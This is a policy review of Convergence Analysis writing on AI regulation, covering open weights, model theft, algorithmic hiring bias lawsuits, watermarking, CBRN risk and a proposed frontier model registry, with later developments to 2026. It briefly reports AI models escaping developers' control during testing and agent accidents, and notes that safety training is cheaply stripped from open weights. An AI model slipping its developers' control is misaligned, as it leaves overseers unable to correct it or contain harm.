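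That danger comes largely from how easily users can undo safety training. Researchers at Palisade Research removed it from Llama 2, and one of them put the cost at around $200 even for the largest version. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block an abusive user or repair a flaw, but it can't recall weights once they are published. McKernon and Cheng concluded that the potential harm from open models would grow as the models became more capable.

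Supporters of open models argue that people can misuse proprietary models too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. More than 1,800 people signed a statement organised by Mozilla that made this case. Others fear that closed models will leave the wealth and power from AI with a few companies. Greater capability strengthens the arguments on both sides. More capable open models could do more harm in the worst case, as McKernon and Cheng said, but they are also more useful to researchers, small companies and people defending computer systems. The case for restricting a particular model depends on how much that model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools, which McKernon and Cheng do not address in their argument. They did mention a compromise called "structured access", in which outsiders use a model through a controlled service without receiving its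 weights.

The US report commissioned by the 2023 Executive Order took the comparative view. According to Meyer and Tsang's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, it recommended collecting more evidence before regulating open models but did not rule out restrictions. The Trump administration has been more favourable to open models, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them. China's proposed export controls of October 2026 would also exempt technology that is already public.

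### Protecting closed models from theft

A thief who obtained a closed model's weights could strip out its safety training just as the user of an open model can. In Convergence Analysis' *Cybersecurity of Frontier AI Models*, Cheng and McKernon still expected security laws to change little. Leading developers already had large security teams and a strong commercial reason to protect their models. Regulators had enforced data protection law only sporadically and probably lacked the skill to assess a frontier developer's defences. Cheng and McKernon expected any duties governments did impose to fall on a handful of companies, as the American reporting duty already did. That duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the post mistakenly gives as operations per second.

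Yet Cheng and McKernon also thought it "highly likely" that a prominent AI company would soon suffer a data breach involving a frontier model. The two judgements are hard to reconcile. If well-funded companies with every reason to protect their models will probably fail, their incentives may be too weak. A company has an incentive to spend on security up to the amount that a theft would cost it, but that amount does not include all the harm to others if a criminal group or a hostile government uses the stolen model. They described the interests of companies and regulators as well aligned. Both want security, but regulators have reason to want more of it than companies would choose to buy.

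The forecast of a breach has come true in a limited sense. In January 2025 researchers found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had exposed chat histories and access keys, as R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recounts. A year later an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. In early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal messages, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024. None of these cases involved a leading model's weights. OpenAI's long silence weakens the argument against mandates, because regulators could learn through a reporting duty about failures that companies would rather keep quiet.

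Later rules have been modest. Since August 2025 the EU has required adequate protection for models with systemic risk, and California makes the largest developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. The federal reporting duty ended when the 2023 Executive Order was revoked. As Cheng and McKernon predicted, the remaining rules apply to few companies. There is little public evidence on whether the rules have changed any company's defences. Some researchers want stricter rules. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Researchers peg AI 'frontier model' cybersecurity challenges in comments to White House* that a group at Georgia Tech had urged strong controls on frontier development and cited attacks from China. RAND examined seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care, for lessons that AI developers could use. The government regulated security in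 those industries even though companies already had commercial reasons to avoid disaster.

### Proving that an algorithm is biased

An algorithm can learn to discriminate without being told to. Convergence Analysis' *AI Discrimination Requirements* describes a hiring system at Amazon that engineers had made neutral to phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It still favoured men, because it had linked words like "executed" and "captured" with male applicants. Such bias usually comes from the training data, and rebalancing the data tends to make a system less accurate.

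Cheng and McKernon thought that bias might be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person. A recruiter's reasons are hard to reconstruct, and experiments on human decisions are slow and raise ethical problems. A statistician with access to an algorithm can run many applications through it and measure what affects the score. Cheng and McKernon expected that by April 2029 companies that run high-risk algorithms would face class actions, and a US court would have produced at least one standard framework for judging whether an algorithm is biased.

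The class actions had already begun. In 2022, rental applicants sued SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords (The Verge, 2024). They alleged that its scores disadvantaged people with housing vouchers, especially Black and Hispanic applicants. The court gave preliminary approval to a $2.275 million settlement on 25 April 2024, three weeks after the forecast (GBLS, *Preliminary Approval of Settlement Granted in Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action*, 2024). SafeRent did not admit fault (Fortune, 2024) but accepted five years of limits on how it scores voucher holders. Because the parties settled, the case produced no legal test for later courts to follow.

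The more important case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within minutes. His suit relies on disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the motive. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. Holland & Knight (2025) distinguish this from a class action because people have to opt in. More than 15,000 people have opted in.

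Lin called the central issue, whether the software disadvantages applicants over 40, "susceptible to common proof", according to MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025). This supports part of Cheng and McKernon's reasoning. If hundreds of employers use one system, evidence about it may bear on all their decisions, whereas evidence about one recruiter is little help in judging another. Workday disputes that its software is a single system, saying that two companies built the three features at issue and that each customer configures them separately.

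Their argument also assumed access to the algorithm, which the applicants have struggled to get. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). In November Workday argued that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, since the data they did obtain contained no ages. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2027 Lin will hear Workday's request to break up the collective.

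Employers may become more secretive about their use of AI. *AI on the Layoff List* (2026), by the law firm Butzel, advises employers to run bias tests through lawyers so that opponents in court cannot see them. Many applicants also do not know that an employer used AI, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives this as one possible reason for the small number of lawsuits.

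No court has yet produced the framework that Cheng and McKernon expected. In June 2026 Lin let most of the remaining claims continue, including one that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She has ruled on who can be sued and on what legal theory, but has not set out how to measure bias. Quinn Emanuel find that courts have so far accepted that both the companies using AI and the vendors supplying it can be liable.

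Newer cases could still provide a test. Twenty-six current and former Meta employees alleged in July 2026 that the company chose people for redundancy partly on the basis of activity data, which counts against anyone on medical or family leave. Meta says that people made the decisions. A suit by job applicants against the hiring platform Eightfold relies on credit-reporting law, so the applicants don't have to prove bias. They allege that Eightfold compiled profiles of them without the required disclosures or consent, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

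Meanwhile, government enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, though private plaintiffs can still rely on the doctrine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. A year later a federal judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI discrimination law while the developer xAI challenged it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. With the EU's high-risk rules delayed until December 2027, private lawsuits are the main test of Cheng and McKernon's forecast.

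### Labels and watermarks

A label openly marks something as made by AI, while a watermark is a signal that a machine can detect but a person may not notice. Convergence Analysis' *AI Disclosures* explains a simple way to hide a watermark in an image. If a pixel's brightness is 73, or 1001001 in binary, changing the last digit makes it 72, and nobody will see the difference. The last digits of many pixels can together carry a message.

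Compressing the image can destroy a mark like this. Other methods adjust the frequencies that make up the image, so the mark survives compression and added noise. However, a sturdier mark is easier for an adversary to find because it changes the content more.

Text is harder to mark because it contains less noise in which to hide a signal. McKernon and Cheng thought neither legislators nor AI companies were considering hidden marks in text much. That soon changed for companies. In October 2024 Google DeepMind published a method it had already tried in its Gemini chatbot. A language model often has several acceptable choices for the next word, and the method uses a secret key to favour some of them. Software with the key can check whether a passage contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. Short passages offer too few choices for a reliable check, and a thorough paraphrase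 can remove the pattern.

McKernon and Cheng considered labels and watermarks cheap and worth requiring, as long as nobody expected them to identify all AI content. Watermarks could also help investigators trace a harmful image to the model that made it. But motivated users can remove either, and small developers may ignore the rules. McKernon and Cheng cited a 2020 survey in which only 11.8% of sampled British websites complied with EU data protection law. They also expected disputes over what counts as AI-generated, since photo editors now use AI to extend or retouch ordinary pictures. Users who control the software of an open model can often switch its watermark off, a difficulty the post does not discuss.

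Governments have mostly accepted the case for labelling AI-generated content. China's stricter labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and they make online platforms check uploads for the hidden label. This check partly addresses the problem of people removing visible labels, since the hidden label may remain. BowerGroupAsia's *AI-Generated Content Labeling* finds that several Indo-Pacific countries have introduced compulsory labels since 2025.

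The EU's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Liu (2026) says in *From Disclosure to Detection* that California's began the same day, but PYMNTS's *EU, California Converge on AI Transparency Rules, Shifting Focus to Enterprise Governance* dates them to 2027. California's legislature had scheduled its law to cover AI developers first and large platforms later, which may explain the difference.

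Labelling still works least well for text. An early draft of the EU's code of practice on marking proposed a digitally signed certificate of origin for plain text, according to Reed Smith's *AI Transparency in the UK and EU*. Such a certificate can show where a document came from, but it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

### Weapons hazards

McKernon and Cheng used their strongest language in Convergence Analysis' *AI and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Hazards*, where they called current and planned regulation "wholly insufficient" and said AI could plausibly contribute to an unprecedented pandemic within a decade. They wanted binding safety and security rules for dual-use models, which have both civilian and dangerous uses, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories can buy custom DNA by post, and screening means the supplier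 checks the sequence and the customer before sending it.

The 2024 review cited studies by RAND and OpenAI which found that the language models of the time were no more useful than a web search for biological or chemical misuse. But later in the same post, it stated that AI was "demonstrably" already lowering the barrier to making such weapons.

The two statements concern partly different kinds of AI. RAND and OpenAI tested general language models, whereas McKernon and Cheng's most striking example was a specialised drug-discovery model. Researchers had redirected it from avoiding toxic molecules to seeking them, and in under six hours it listed 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. But experts ran that experiment, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. The experiment showed that a specialist could misuse such a tool, but did not show that a novice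 could now do what had once needed a specialist. The studies of language models were small, so their failure to find a significant advantage did not prove that none existed. "Demonstrably" was too strong, although the worry about later models was reasonable. The US Department of Homeland Security shared that worry. Its April 2024 report concluded that AI would make CBRN attacks easier to conceive and carry out, according to *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024).

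Newer evidence gives more reason for concern but is still mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, though the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual steps. The models tested are now well over a year old. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, add that AI can also improve detection and crisis response, so misuse alone does not determine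 its net effect on security.

Screening is useful whatever that evidence shows, because it applies at the point where a design becomes physical material. It would also catch someone who had used no AI. The 2023 Executive Order led to a federal screening framework in April 2024, but the framework covered only purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and make it easier to enforce. They missed the deadline. Other American buyers could still use suppliers that did not screen, so the US had not adopted the general requirement that McKernon and Cheng wanted.

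Binding rules for models have advanced further. The EU's code of practice lists CBRN weapons among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, and California's frontier law covers models that give expert-level help in making such weapons. Both leave developers much of the responsibility for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

On nuclear weapons, McKernon and Cheng worried more about armed forces giving unpredictable systems a part in launch decisions than about AI helping someone build a bomb. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement was a political statement with no means of verification.

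## From surveying model registries to proposing one, March to October 2024

A model registry is a government database in which developers must record their AI models. In March 2024 Cheng and McKernon compared the registries of China, the EU and the US in Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries*. They considered China's the earliest and most comprehensive. Under rules announced in 2021, companies had 10 days after launching a recommendation algorithm to register it if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They had to supply basic details and their own assessment of the algorithm. Later rules extended the registry to synthetic media and generative AI.

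The EU's AI Act provided for a database of high-risk systems, which Cheng and McKernon expected to serve mainly as a contact directory. In the US, the 2023 Executive Order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including planned training, ownership of the model's weights, security measures and red-team test results. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 11 and a half days.

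Cheng and McKernon treated each government's choice of what to register as evidence of what it wanted. The Chinese and European choices fitted their wider view that China prioritized social control and the EU prioritized citizens' rights. The US selected models by computing power and asked how companies protected them, because it saw the theft of a leading model as a threat to national security. It also set its threshold above every existing model, which they took as a sign that it did not want to slow American developers.

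This reasoning works better for China and the US than for the EU, because the post leaves out a second European reporting duty. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train. This duty depends on the model's power, much as the American one did. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

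### A registry without licences

Cheng and McKernon expected governments to build further regulation on their registries. Later that year McKernon led a much longer paper, with the same main title as the post, that proposed a more informative kind of registry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) recommended that national governments require developers to register frontier models. Cheng and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield were co-authors. Hadfield had made a similar case a year earlier. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for confidential registration of models slightly above the level of GPT-4, and for a law against using unregistered ones.

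The registry would have four purposes. Officials could monitor what the leading models can do and what risks they carry. Regulators could find the models a rule applies to and check whether their developers obey it. Legislators could base new rules on recorded facts, such as a model's size or its abilities in biology. And the civil servants running the registry would gain technical knowledge that companies now largely keep to themselves.

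McKernon and colleagues wanted governments to know at least as much about AI as they do about some other industries, and much of their argument rests on comparisons with those industries. American drug manufacturers register their factories and products with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The EU's REACH regulation requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, along with data on its safety. Laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must tell the US government who has access to them.

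But these registers come with stronger powers. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, the most worrying chemicals need special authorisation under REACH, and inspectors check what the laboratories report. The comparisons show that registration is normal and affordable, but they are weaker evidence that registration alone improves safety.

McKernon and colleagues left such powers out on purpose. Licences, which determine who may release a product, and mandatory standards, which determine how those developers must behave, suit mature industries where regulators know which precautions work. Evaluations and security standards for AI were too immature for this approach, so a licence would slow releases to enforce requirements that nobody fully understood. Developers would instead report what they already knew, including the results of any evaluations they had chosen to run.

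An entry would also cover the developer's legal identity and security measures, and the model's purpose, openness, size, training compute, data and general architecture. The paper's executive summary includes the provenance of training data as a requirement, but its detailed recommendations omit it. Developers treat their data sources as a competitive advantage, and disclosing them could expose a company to lawsuits.

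### Which models would have to register

McKernon and colleagues wanted to leave out existing models and catch the next generation. They gave example thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters (many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token)
- at least 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or shown to make dangerous work in such a field easier

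The high-risk fields are biology, cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

The first three thresholds are linked, because training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token:

$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$

Training a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. The model would meet none of the three general thresholds, although it would take about two and a half times as much compute as the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a leading open model when the proposal appeared.

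McKernon and colleagues also count fine-tuning and other later training, so the developer could add only about 4% more compute before reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations. However, they would accept reported figures within 10% of the true value, so a developer that had used 1.05 × 10^26 operations could report 9.5 × 10^25 and stay off the registry.

The threshold for high-risk fields could matter more than the other three. It is about a third of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so almost every serious general model exceeds it. Such a model would have to register once someone had shown that it made cyberattacks, for example, much easier. McKernon and colleagues did not specify how strong that demonstration must be.

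They wrote that no model had reached 10^26 operations by mid-2024. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with several times that many. The best closed models of late 2026 have very probably passed the threshold too, but outsiders cannot compile a reliable list of those that have because most developers keep their figures private.

Some very capable models would fall far below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek would have had to register it only under the rule for high-risk fields.

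### Registering once, and registering again

Under the proposal, developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. China gives them 10 days after launch to register. McKernon and colleagues decided against requiring registration during development because developers can't report final compute or test results until training ends, and many experimental models are never released.

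One product can have dozens of variants. GPT-3, for example, began as eight models and had grown to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues suggested letting developers group related models into a "family", much as the FDA lets manufacturers register different strengths of one drug together. Developers would describe only the most capable version on each measure. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

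If each version becomes the baseline for the next, a developer could double compute through four 19% increases without a full submission. A requirement to check and update every entry twice a year would limit how long such growth could stay hidden. The US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would put constant pressure on companies and reveal little more about safety.

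The proposal's two-year limit makes its three-year limit redundant. A version released more than three years after its family's first registration would need a full submission, but any model released after more than two years would have to start a new family. McKernon and colleagues offered three years only as an example, and a shorter period, such as one year, would let the rule apply.

Model families also give developers a reason to group all their models into one family. McKernon and colleagues would discourage this by making every model in a family meet the strictest requirement that applied to any of them. A developer that grouped a small chatbot with a model capable of serious cyberattacks would have to protect both equally well.

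### Enforcement and secrecy

The main pressure on developers would come from their customers. Businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was on the registry, or be fined. McKernon and colleagues compared this to American employers' duty to check that their staff may legally work in the country. They called the mechanism "injunctive action", although it depends on a legal duty for buyers rather than a court order. They expected it to work best between businesses, since prosecuting everyone who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money.

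A customer usually cannot tell how much compute went into a model, and so cannot tell whether an unregistered model is illegal or too small to need registering. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to solve this by guaranteeing in their contracts that they had registered a model or did not need to. Contracts help less with open models, which people can download without negotiating one. If a foreign developer refused to register an open model, the government might be able to punish only the model's users.

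Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of their annual turnover or a fixed daily fine. McKernon and colleagues did not set the percentage, but one precedent they cited was Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, about 4.6% of its turnover.

Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could check whether a model was registered, and developers could display a certificate like the padlock that browsers show for secure websites. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and keep test results away from people looking for a dangerous model. McKernon and colleagues also argued that a private registry would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from companies, so governments could create it sooner. But the secrecy would prevent researchers and journalists from judging whether officials had acted on what they learned.

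National governments would run the registry. New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki keep registers of algorithms that their own city governments use, but a city would struggle to enforce rules against large AI companies. An international body would need many countries to agree. McKernon and colleagues also advised governments not to outsource the work. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft, and investigators later blamed weaknesses in that process for crashes. Running the registry would also give officials expertise, which was one of the registry's purposes.

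### Objections

The proposal received little public discussion, and McKernon and colleagues' summary drew no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the objections to the proposal appear in the paper itself.

One objection is the burden on developers. McKernon and colleagues replied that companies already have most of the information, and that only a handful can afford to train a frontier model. This is convincing for large companies, but it will become less so as training gets cheaper and smaller companies cross the thresholds, which the paper acknowledges.

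Leaks are a more serious worry, because the registry would put secrets from competing companies in one place. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, discovered in 2015, and a break-in by a nun and two other pacifists at a site that held 100 tons of enriched uranium. To reduce the risk, they proposed collecting less information. Developers would not report where their data centres were or give enough detail for anyone to copy a model. Officials would still hold results from tests of dangerous abilities and descriptions of each company's defences, so a breach could do real damage.

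Companies may also fear that registration is a first step to heavier regulation. McKernon and colleagues denied that they intended it as a "foot in the door", but they listed licences, restricted access and compulsory off-switches among the rules that a registry could later support. Hadfield and colleagues had been more direct in 2023, calling registration a foundation for licensing wherever the public saw a need for it. The fear is reasonable, but recent American history suggests that a registry does less to bring about heavier regulation than either side assumed. Members of Congress proposed licensing in 2026 even though the federal reporting duty had ended along with the 2023 Executive Order, and supporters of the proposals pointed to accidents and whistleblowers.

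Training compute also becomes a poorer guide to danger as algorithms improve. By the faster of the paper's two estimates, the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, so an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2024 would take an eighth of that two years later. McKernon and colleagues planned to keep revising the thresholds and to replace them with evaluations when those improved. But a government that lowered its threshold to keep up would have to register many more models, including ordinary ones, and the registry would no longer be small enough to keep the burden acceptable.

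The most important weakness is that developers could use a model inside the company for months without registering it. McKernon and colleagues accepted that a model could cause harm before release, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing or someone stole the weights. They wanted governments to eventually examine models during development, but thought this would need far more staff and cooperation. They also argued that public release greatly increases the danger, because many more people can then misuse the model.

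By 2026 that compromise had become harder to defend. In September, after a summer of accidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, complaining that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted models examined before internal as well as external use. They also argued that transparency was not enough without binding standards, an argument that would count against a registry with none. McKernon and colleagues had reason to avoid fixed safety standards in 2024, but requiring developers to report a model before using it internally would not have needed any.

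### What governments have done instead

No government appears to have adopted the whole design. The EU's AI Act comes closest for the most powerful models. Its notification threshold is a tenth of the proposal's main one, although McKernon and colleagues wrongly described the two as about the same. Developers must keep records of a model's architecture, size and training compute for the EU's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act does not make customers check that a developer has notified the Commission.

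In the US, the nearest equivalent is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). They had earlier released a broader draft that also covered the workforce and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

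The July bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That closely matches the registry's first threshold. The bill would also keep assessment reports confidential by exempting them from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Its other requirements go well beyond registration. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to Capitol Releases.

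Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main condition |
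|---|---|---|
| Registry (2024) | Developers, if they choose to | Registration before public release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

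The SAFE AI Act would most directly address the registry's gap in covering internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. But most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered its biggest problem. McKernon and colleagues' registry required so little that a government could probably have started it sooner.

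None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and federal oversight still depended on voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August five Democratic senators demanded to know how it worked and called the standards for judging a model's risk opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the arrangement self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December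 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.
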